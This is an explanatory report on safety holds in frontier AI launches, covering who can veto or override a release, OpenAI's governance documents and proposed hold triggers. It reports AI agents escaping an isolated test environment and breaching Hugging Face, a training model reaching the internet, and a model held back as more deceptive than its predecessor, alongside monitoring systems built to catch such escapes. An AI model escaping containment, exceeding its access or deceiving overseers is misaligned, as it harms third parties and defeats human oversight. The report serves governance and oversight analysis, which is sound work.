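# Safety holds on AI model launches: who can veto a release, how vetoes are overridden, and how often they are used

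## What a safety hold is and where it falls in a model launch

A safety hold is a decision to stop or delay an AI model's training, internal use or release until the developer meets a stated safety condition. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and their best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many frontier developers have published policies on when they would hold a model back. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threats in them were a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, a model that automates cyberattacks, and a model that does AI research at expert level and so accelerates AI development.

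### The stages of a launch

What a hold can stop depends on how far the model has got.

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, over weeks or months. They save copies along the way, which evaluators can test while the run continues. At this stage, the company can stop the run or decline to start the next, larger one. A stopped run can usually resume from the last saved copy, so the company mostly loses time and the use of its chips. Only a hold this early can prevent a more capable model from existing, which matters for dangers that arise even without a release, such as theft of the weights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability. A model with "Critical" capability must have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

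The next stage is internal deployment, when the company's own staff and systems use the model. Engineers may have it write code and run experiments well before any customer has access. The company can cut off internal access entirely or impose a narrower limit, such as requiring a person to approve each step the model takes. This stage is easy to overlook because a hold on release doesn't stop the company from using the model internally.

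A hold can also come at launch review, where reviewers decide whether the test results and planned safeguards are good enough for the model to move to the next stage. A company may run one review before internal use and another before public release. A hold at this point can cover all or part of the launch. For example, the company might release the model only to a few vetted customers. Because somebody could have called a hold at any review, a count of holds means little without the number of reviews.

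After release, the company can still withdraw the model, switch users back to an older one or turn off a feature, but some of the harm may already be done. If the company has published the weights, which let anyone run the model on their own machines, it can't recall the copies. The policies that METR compared typically provide for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, so a finding that warrants a hold can come at any of these stages.

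### The vocabulary, in one invented case

An escalation framework is the set of written rules for passing a safety concern from whoever finds it to whoever can stop the launch. To illustrate its terms, suppose a fictional company, Harrow, is about to release a model.

Harrow's reviewers ask for a rerun of the hacking tests because half of the first run crashed. The launch slips by four days, but nobody records a hold, so this is an *informal delay*. The biology results then show that untrained volunteers, with the model's help, planned a piece of laboratory work that Harrow's rules list as grounds for stopping a launch. This result is a *trigger*, an event or finding that requires or permits a hold. Harrow's safety committee, which has written authority to stop launches, votes to stop this one and records the vote, which makes the decision a *formal hold*. The committee also sets the *release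 condition*, which is what Harrow must show before the hold lifts. Here, outside testers must attack the model's safeguards for two weeks and fail to get the biology answers.

The head of product objects, but her objection has no effect because the committee has a *veto*, the power to stop a launch without the agreement of those who want it. On day nine, a competitor releases a similar model. Harrow's chief executive, who outranks the committee under the company's rules, orders the launch with five days of testing left. This is an *override*, a higher authority's decision to proceed despite a hold, a veto or a recommendation to stop.

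If the head of research had stopped the launch herself by messaging her team to wait until the safeguards improved, Harrow would still have had a safety hold. It would not have been a formal one, because she had no written authority to make it and perhaps nobody kept the message. The four-day slip may also have protected the public as much as the committee's vote did. The practical difference is whether there is a record, because anyone counting holds later can include only the recorded ones.

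A description of a veto is also incomplete unless it includes whom the veto binds. The committee's veto bound the head of product but not the chief executive.

### Advice, approval and veto

The name of a company's safety body, such as "council", "board" or "advisory group", is a poor guide to its powers. A better test is what happens to the launch when the body objects and when it stays silent.

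If the body only advises, the launch can go ahead whether the body objects or stays silent. The people in charge may find it awkward to ignore a written objection, which gives it some weight, but the rules allow them to. If the launch needs the body's approval, the body can block it by not responding. If the body has a veto but no approval role, the launch goes ahead unless the body acts to stop it. To use its veto, the body must learn of the launch early enough to read the evidence, so a company could make the veto useless by telling the body only on the morning of the release.

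Proposals for outside oversight differ in the same way. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology contrasts a plan from OpenAI, in which the evaluator cannot block deployment, with one from Anthropic, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

### Where companies write their rules down

If a company has public rules for stopping, they are in its safety framework, the published policy on how it handles severe AI risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, dates the first frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. As of December 2025, METR had found twelve published frameworks.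 California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

METR identified nine elements that recur in these policies. Most concern technical questions, such as which capability levels would signal danger, how to test for them, and how to protect the model weights. Two others are conditions for halting deployment, which nine of the twelve policies contained, and conditions for halting development, which eight contained.

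The rules on safety holds rarely appear in one place. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has separate sections on how the company determines that a risk is acceptable, how it responds to safety incidents, and how it allocates responsibility for managing risk, all of which are relevant to a hold. Anyone writing such a document from scratch can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a public-domain template written from the viewpoint of a hypothetical developer.

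### Twelve frameworks, scored

Most of these documents don't make clear who could stop a launch. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), first published in December 2025 and since revised. The team works at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, and covered the same twelve companies as METR. One finding in its summary is that "it is not clear who has final decision or veto rights."

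The team scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't address, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for moderate treatment with important gaps, and so on up to 100%. Researchers split the first round of scoring between them, and two others then reviewed every score. A promise worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

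Scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% (the paper's conclusion gives 51%). On governance, which covers decisions, challenge and oversight, that company would score 75% against a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas assessed. So companies could improve their governance rules substantially by borrowing from each other, without waiting for better science.

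One criterion is close to the definition of a safety hold. It requires a policy to put development on hold if a company cannot show that its safeguards are adequate, and to keep it on hold until they are. No framework scored above 50% on it, and eight of the twelve scored 25% or less. METR's counts of nine and eight are much more favorable because METR recorded whether a policy contained conditions for halting, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firmly the company had bound itself. Even so, some of their 50% scores are generous. xAI is one of the four companies with that score, based on a statement that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if it finds the risks "material and unjustifiable".

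That "may" is typical. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions such as pausing development. Sometimes this wording replaced a firmer commitment. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may notify" them. A company that promised only to consider a pause doesn't break its promise by not pausing, and outsiders have no way to show otherwise.

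There is a reasonable case for soft wording, because nobody knows yet which tests and safeguards will work, and a rigid rule could force a company to stop over a badly designed test. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework meant to help the company learn, but they object that laws and outside observers increasingly treat the same documents as commitments to check. It also seems to me that companies shouldn't extend this defence to the decision procedure, since uncertainty about biology tests is a reason to leave some room in a threshold but not to omit who makes the decision.

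The assessment is harder to interpret on that point than its summary suggests. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored 50% or more for their protocols on whether to proceed with a model, the strongest part of their decision rules. Many companies therefore describe how they make launch decisions. Executives typically have final authority, and the gap is mostly in who could stop them. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on having someone whose job is to challenge management's decisions, and only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored above 25% on oversight by a board risk committee.

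The scores have limits as evidence. They measure documents, so a company with strict private rules and a thin public framework does badly, and one that ignores a detailed framework does well. SaferAI also helped G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that came third, to write its framework, as the team discloses. And some of the texts have changed. The team assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy; version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally. Google published a new version in April 2026. The individual scores will keep going out of date, but the gaps they exposed are a good guide to what to check in any framework, old or new:

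1. The triggers. Find the events or test results that lead to a hold, and check whether the company "will" stop when one occurs or "may" consider it.
2. The veto holder. Look for a named person or body, the stages at which they can act, and the most senior person they can stop.
3. The override rule. Someone at the top can usually set a hold aside, whether or not the framework mentions it. A written rule identifies that person and obliges them to record their reasons.
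4. The record of use. Look for the number of holds in a given period and the number of launch reviews in the same period. Without them, a reader can't tell a working veto from one that nobody has ever tried to use.

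## Finding out who can stop a launch: what the companies' documents say

OpenAI's rules on who can stop a launch are spread across several documents that don't fully agree with one another. The strongest veto is in an agreement with the attorney general of California, not in the company's safety framework.

None of this can be assumed to apply to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or any other developer. Anyone judging those companies has to check each one's own documents for who recommends, who decides, who can veto, who can overrule, and whether the company reports any of it.

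The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Inside the company, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from several departments, reviews models before release. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor.

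### The Safety Advisory Group recommends and the chief executive decides

Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the fullest account of the chain. The framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, some systems that only staff use, and major changes to existing models, such as publishing the weights.

Before deployment, a model goes through automated tests, and the SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The SAG then decides whether the model has crossed one of the framework's capability thresholds or whether more evidence is needed, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, how well they work and how much risk remains.

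The SAG can respond to that report by recommending deployment, asking for more tests of the safeguards, or finding the safeguards insufficient and recommending stronger ones or a different kind of release. The framework doesn't list a flat recommendation not to release as an option. Under the framework, the SAG should also "strive" for advice that is "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

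If the SAG finds the safeguards insufficient, its finding is only a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The finding ought to stop the launch, since OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk, but Leadership makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, because the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG therefore has no veto, and a launch can go ahead even if the group never answers.

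The group's independence is also limited. Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. One appointee of the chief executive can therefore settle the group's position. OpenAI says it keeps terms short to bring in fresh perspectives while retaining some experience. But this means that a member who objects to a launch depends on the person responsible for that launch for reappointment.

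The SAG does make the final decision on two questions that come before the launch review. It approves the threat models, descriptions of how a model could lead to severe harm, and it decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. The second power matters because a model outside the framework never reaches the review. For changes to the framework, as for launches, the SAG recommends and leadership decides. The chief executive can therefore amend the rules as well as apply them, subject to the board.

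Suppose the SAG finds a model's protections against hacking inadequate, and the chief executive releases it anyway. OpenAI has promised to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The framework does not require the chief executive to record why he rejected the advice. For major deployments, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasons for deploying, but it does not promise to disclose that the SAG objected.

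If the chief executive accepted the objection and dropped the launch, the public would probably learn even less, because the promise to publish applies to deployments.

The framework covers oversight above the chief executive only briefly. The SSC gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions and can require reports. Judging from this document alone, only the full board can intervene. It "may reverse a decision" where necessary and order a different course.

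### What the California memorandum gives the board committee

That conclusion would be wrong, and it was already doubtful when OpenAI published the framework. Two months earlier, in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the SSC had "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

The committee's authority goes back to a written resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. Around that time, OpenAI reported that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model and would receive regular reports on later models.

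The clearest statement came with OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, and California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. The memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) lists the conditions on which the attorney general agreed not to object. Four of its clauses bear directly on who can stop a launch:

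- Clause 8 covers motive. On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the members of the SSC must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- Clause 9 makes the SSC a committee of the nonprofit rather than the company. It promises a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- Clause 10 bars the SSC's chair from the company's board. The chair may still attend all of that board's meetings and those of its committees, and receives the information its directors regularly get.
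- Clause 11 confirms that the SSC can require mitigation measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release".

Under the last of these, the SSC can stop a model that has passed every test in the Preparedness Framework, and the chief executive can't answer the committee by pointing to the results. This puts the SSC in a much stronger position than the SAG. It also protects against dangers that the people who wrote the thresholds might have overlooked, which is a weakness of any rule based on thresholds.

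The memorandum is less clear about what happens if the SSC does nothing. The committee's silence would block a launch if the launch needed its approval, but not if the committee only had the power to "require" a halt. The memorandum includes both powers, softens the approval right with the word "effective", and leaves the details to the contract between the two organisations, which OpenAI had to send to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not told the public how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders don't know which company actions need the committee's approval.

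It is also unclear how early in a model's life the SSC can step in. Clause 9 refers to "model development and deployment", which would include training and use by staff. But the most severe example of a mitigation measure in Clause 11 is halting a release, and the clause doesn't mention halting a training run. A broad reading would let the committee halt training, though a company lawyer could argue for a narrower one. Anyone drafting a similar clause can avoid this dispute by listing the stages at which the committee can act.

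No clause addresses whether the nonprofit's full board can overrule the SSC, which is its own committee. The nonprofit can change the committee's authority, but it must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change. That clause does not give the attorney general a right to refuse the change. Still, the chief executive can't remove the committee's power by editing the Preparedness Framework. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco.

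Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The terms also require that, within a year, at least two nonprofit directors, including the SSC's chair, not serve on the company's board.

Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, told LAist, a Los Angeles news outlet, that the committee would have a "pretty active role" under the deal. The deal's text supports him on the committee's powers.

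### The document written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published another set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer document has a firm rule on when to hold a model. If the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI commits that "the model is not deployed unless" it adds measures that sufficiently reduce the risk. Many frameworks use "may" where this document uses "is not". The document is much vaguer about who decides. A model within acceptable levels "may be approved" for continued development and internal use, but the sentence doesn't name the approver. OpenAI writes down a justification for accepting the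 risk, "informed by" the SAG's recommendations. Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework has more on deployment decisions.

The document mentions the SSC only as a body that sees material updates to the document "for oversight". It omits the SSC's power to halt a release, which OpenAI had confirmed to the attorney general seven months earlier. The only new overseers are the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the models in the EU, who "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes. The document does not state whether they could stop a European launch that the chief executive had approved.

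Not For Private Gain calls this a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, and has a good case on the decision chain. In the older text, the SAG is responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient, while in the newer one it mostly gives advice. The older text also applies more widely to models in internal use. In it, the company promises to work with outside testers under certain conditions, while under the newer text it "may solicit and obtain input".

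The label is less fair to the document as a whole. The Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it adds manipulation of the public as a risk category. It therefore covers smaller disasters but gives less detail about who decides. This tradeoff matters because, as Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the newer framework. The memorandum gives the firmest account of the SSC's powers, while the fullest account of the chief executive's powers is in a policy that OpenAI wrote for itself.

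### The rewrite promised in August 2026

By the summer of 2026 the Preparedness Framework was out of date. It predated the restructuring, so it didn't distinguish the nonprofit's board from the company's, and it didn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, and had written that it expected to update it before any model reached "Critical", the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds.

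In July, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early evidence also suggested that an unreleased model, Astra, might be "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

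OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the rewrite by mid-November 2026, though the evidence is indirect. On 1 September, it designated Astra its first "Critical" model in *Path to Astra*, which linked to the company's page on the April 2025 framework. On 5 November, it gave another model the same rating "under its safety framework", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The November rating proves little by itself because a revised framework could have kept the same levels. OpenAI may also be working from a new version that it hasn't published.

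So OpenAI reached the "Critical" level without first publishing the update it had said it expected to make. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical" standard. Leadership makes the final decisions, so it also decides when that condition is met. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards at the moment it needed them. If the company had settled the standard a year earlier, the SAG could have compared the safeguards with a text written without Astra's release in mind.

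OpenAI did publish a post on 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. This improves on a process centred on release because it adds a review before staff start using a model for practical work. The post also mentions new "safety cases", a term that usually means structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

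The sentence on who checks the decisions is weaker. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and "overseen" by the SSC. In the Preparedness Framework, the SAG is responsible for reviewing the evidence on each deployment the framework covers. If "may" is deliberate, the SAG now reviews only some of those deployments. A more generous reading is that reviews at every stage produce many more decisions than before, and the SAG doesn't need to see each one. The wording fits both readings and doesn't identify who makes the determinations.

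A blog post can't reduce the SSC's authority, because the memorandum requires notice to the attorney general before any material change. But staff may well follow the newest text they have. By late 2026 they had one text in which the SAG "may" review a decision, another in which it must, and the memorandum, which lets the SSC stop the launch regardless of the SAG's recommendation.

OpenAI has also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. The entry places this after the Hugging Face incident, while *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page, puts it just before. The Frontier Governance Framework still lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who can propose changes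 to it. Readers of the published documents can no longer be sure who prepares the evidence that reaches the SAG, though moving the work doesn't necessarily make it worse.

### The dispute over whether the committee can use its powers

Critics of the SSC mostly accept that its formal powers are strong. They doubt that a handful of board members can use them.

Not For Private Gain made this case in September 2026. All SSC members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants. The nonprofit also had no chief executive of its own. A committee in that position has to judge long technical reports without its own analysts, possibly in the last days before a launch.

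The SSC may have staff despite the lack of public evidence, since OpenAI publishes very little about how the committee works. The SSC can also question OpenAI's safety and security teams, and OpenAI promised it regular contact with them. This helps with expertise more than with independence, because those teams work for the chief executive, whose decisions the committee may need to reverse.

Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, technology and other resources it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore use the clause to get the SSC a staff even if the company objected. *OpenAI Report Card* goes too far in claiming that the memorandum requires proper staffing for the SSC, because the clause covers the nonprofit's needs in general and doesn't mention the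 committee.

The two boards have nearly the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* counts eleven nonprofit directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The difficulty is that those nine would have to insist on resources for a committee meant to restrain a company they also direct. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in 2026, and according to Not For Private Gain, each runs a business that is a significant OpenAI customer.

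OpenAI's answer to the conflict is mainly legal. Directors must consider only the mission on safety matters, and those on both boards must take yearly training on their duties. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether directors are putting the mission first, since a director can nearly always describe a launch as good for the mission.

One complaint in the September update no longer applies. At the time, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the memorandum required a second such director within a year. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the nonprofit's board. He is an AI safety researcher who has evaluated frontier models at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the SSC and is a non-voting observer on the company's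 board.

The appointment met a deadline and gave the SSC a member who can judge test results himself and watch the company's board at work, but who has no vote there. At least two SSC members are now outside the company's board. The appointment did not settle the question of staff, and nine of the eleven directors still serve on both boards.

Little is publicly known about what the committee has done. Kolter has testified in court that it has delayed models, which is good evidence that it has real power. Outsiders still can't tell how the committee would fare in a serious disagreement with the chief executive, because no such disagreement has become public.

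### Decisions that never reach the committee

The Hugging Face incident exposed a different gap, in how OpenAI decides whether to stop an evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain's reconstruction, on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to one of the company's evaluations, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed later that month.

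These were all decisions about whether to stop something, but none was about a launch. Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly covers deployments, and its process begins with reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). There is a fast track for risks that develop quickly, but someone has to request it. Safety incidents fall under a separate response plan, and under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework staff escalate them "as appropriate". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the earlier warnings.

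More staff or more independent directors would not have helped if the news stopped several levels below the committee. A framework therefore needs a rule for which incidents must reach the veto holder, and how soon. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves that choice to the people who may have underestimated the problem.

### What OpenAI reports about holds and overrides

None of these documents commits OpenAI to publish how often anyone has stopped a launch or overruled an objection. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to give reasons for major deployments. The Frontier Governance Framework commits it to provide a report on each model the framework covers, as well as system cards, which are safety summaries that accompany a launch. Both frameworks focus on models that OpenAI releases, so neither would produce a count of stopped launches.

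The memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year and to make its senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The office could ask about holds in those meetings, but it doesn't have to publish the answers. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose in its first yearly report when and how the Safety and Security Committee had required mitigations or delayed a release, but the memorandum doesn't require that much detail.

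When OpenAI does mention a hold, it can be hard to tell who decided on it. In the November post, OpenAI wrote that "we" were holding back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when more time was needed to meet safety standards. "We" could be the chief executive acting on the SAG's advice, the SSC using its veto, or a product team that wasn't ready. These would be very different evidence about whether the chain works.

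The table sets out OpenAI's three formal documents side by side.

| Question | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | California Attorney General's memorandum, October 2025 | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends? | The SAG | Not covered | The SAG, whose advice informs a written justification |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a designate | The company, with an "effective approval right" for the SSC on safety and security | No named person; refers to Appendix B of the Preparedness Framework |
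| Who can veto? | The board "may reverse a decision"; the SAG cannot block one | The SSC, "up to and including halting the release" | No named body |
| Who can overrule? | Leadership can reject the SAG's advice; the board can reverse leadership | No clause on overruling the SSC; the attorney general gets notice of material changes to its authority | Not covered |
| Does OpenAI report use? | Internal record of SAG decisions; public reasons for major deployments; no count of holds | Yearly public report on the mission; no duty to count holds | Model reports and system cards; no count of holds |

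## Setting the conditions that trigger a hold

Under OpenAI's incident rules, staff escalate a problem "as appropriate", so whoever is on duty has to judge how serious it is while also trying to fix it. A written trigger leaves them less to judge. A company can write one months earlier, before it has a launch date to meet or knows which model the trigger will stop.

NASA writes its launch commit criteria before the countdown starts. These are the conditions on weather, rocket and ground equipment that must be met for a launch to go ahead. One criterion for crewed flights bars a launch for 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the pad or the flight path, unless the team can meet specified conditions. The rule specifies a trigger anyone can check, when the hold ends and the only grounds for an exception, so nobody has to debate how dangerous a particular storm is.

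A fixed list can also work against safety. The night before NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), because cold might stop the seals in the boosters' joints from working. No launch commit criterion covered the temperature of those joints, and a NASA manager objected that the engineers were proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight. So a framework needs triggers for known dangers, plus one that lets somebody stop the launch over a danger not on the list.

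### Six triggers and how to word them

The sample clauses below are invented, and a company would choose its own numbers.

Most frameworks start from capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The hard case is a model that may or may not have reached a threshold, like Astra in August 2026. OpenAI did not wait for certainty before it extended its monitoring requirement to all work in which Astra used tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A trigger can treat doubt the same way:

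> If tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, or reviewers cannot rule out that it has, the model does not move to its next stage. The hold lifts when further tests rule out that the model has reached the threshold, or when the safeguards required at that threshold pass their tests. The veto holder reviews the hold within 14 days.

A company may reasonably release a dangerous capability behind good safeguards, so a hold needs a separate trigger for safeguard failure. The early policies that METR compared provided for a halt if safeguards were "insufficient", which is hard to apply without a named test. One usable test comes from OpenAI, which now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the systems meant to contain them. If one of them gets out, the safeguard has clearly failed.

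If testers defeat a safeguard that the launch depends on, the launch stops. It resumes after the company has fixed the weakness and a different group of testers, working for at least as long as the first, has failed to defeat the repaired safeguard. The veto holder reviews the hold within seven days.

Some failures appear only once a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company had given to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. Before restoring limited access, the company turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and gave users more control. This is a good pattern for an incident trigger because the company had to deal with the cause before it lifted the hold.

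If a model gets around a limit on its access or acts on systems outside its task, staff stop that activity and any other work exposed to the same weakness. Work resumes when the company can explain the cause and has tested a fix. The veto holder gets a written account within 24 hours and decides within three days whether the hold continues.

Alignment tests check whether a model does what its developers and users want, including whether it is honest about its own actions. A company may find it hard to say how much deception is too much, but it can compare a model with the one it would replace. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. For training runs, OpenAI plans to match its response to the severity of the problem, containing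 the worst behaviour immediately, correcting some problems during the run, and correcting others before the next one.

A model does not launch if it deceives users or exceeds its permissions more often than the model it would replace, by more than a margin fixed before testing. The hold ends when a retrained version passes the same tests and a new set that its developers have not seen. The veto holder reviews the hold within 14 days.

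The easiest trigger to write is one that holds a release when a required evaluation has not been run. Without it, a team that is short of time can avoid a bad result by skipping the test.

A required test counts as failed if it is missing, incomplete or run on a different version of the model. The hold lifts when reviewers have valid results. Within two days, the test's owner tells the veto holder when those results will be ready, and on that date the veto holder decides whether the hold continues.

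The last trigger covers what the others miss. People should be able to invoke it without proving the danger, because the Challenger engineers couldn't prove the danger they warned about.

A written objection from a tester, another staff member or an outside evaluator puts a launch on hold. The objector must give reasons but need not identify the cause of the problem. The hold ends when reviewers have answered in writing and the veto holder has accepted their answer. The veto holder decides within five working days.

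### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger requires a hold whenever a specified event occurs, while a discretionary trigger lets someone call a hold if they think the event is serious enough.

Automatic triggers suit events that are easy to verify, such as a missing test. They also protect the person who stops the launch, because that person only has to show that the event happened. But they depend on good measurement, and a company that dislikes holds can choose an easy test. Discretionary triggers can catch dangers that nobody has measured. But the launch goes ahead if the person with the discretion hesitates, and that person gets the blame if a delay turns out to be needless.

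Many rules combine automatic triggers with human judgment. In the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's policy, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, a model that reaches an "alert threshold" automatically sets off a review in which the company's governance bodies approve a response plan. The review need not lead to a hold, since the plan might consist of more monitoring.

OpenAI's newest rule for training and testing comes closer to an automatic stop. OpenAI says software monitors what its models do, with the aim of notifying staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, whereas before, the same uncertainty would have let it continue. The rule still relies on somebody answering the page,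 so OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations when nobody does. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, according to Help Net Security.

Some evidence suggests that the alerts would come in time. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face through the new system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates the system's performance, because OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at spotting these behaviours. Better evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system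 flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one success, and OpenAI would need to publish the false alarms and misses before anyone could work out an error rate.

### Why a hold needs a release condition and a deadline

If nobody has written down what would end a hold, the staff who called it have to negotiate the terms with colleagues who want to launch. They will probably agree on a condition that resembles whatever the team has already done. Staff may also be reluctant to call a hold if they can't tell how long it will last.

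At the deadline, the veto holder lifts the hold, extends it or changes its terms, and records why. If the deadline passes without a decision, the hold should continue. Otherwise, anyone who wanted the launch could get it by keeping the hold off the agenda.

Release conditions often involve retesting, and each retest is another chance to pass by luck. Medical researchers have already worked through this problem. In many clinical trials, an independent monitoring board reviews the results while the trial is running and can recommend stopping early if the treatment is clearly working or clearly doing harm. Researchers commonly accept a result if a useless treatment would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. But if the board applied that standard at each of five reviews, a useless treatment would pass at least once in about 14% of trials.

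The Haybittle-Peto rule deals with this by making the early looks much stricter. The board recommends stopping early for benefit only if a useless treatment would produce a result that strong less than 0.1% of the time. At the end of the trial, the researchers use the ordinary 5% standard. Four early looks under this rule add at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk of a false success. The researchers choose the rule before seeing any results, so nobody can adjust it to fit them.

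When an AI company reruns a failed safety test, it gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. If the test catches 80% of unsafe models, an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing on the first attempt. Its chance of passing at least once rises to 36% with two attempts and 49% with three. These figures assume that errors are independent across attempts. Reruns of one test on the same model probably share some errors, so the real increase would be smaller. Even so, a release condition should limit the number of reruns and require reviewers to consider the failures along with the pass.

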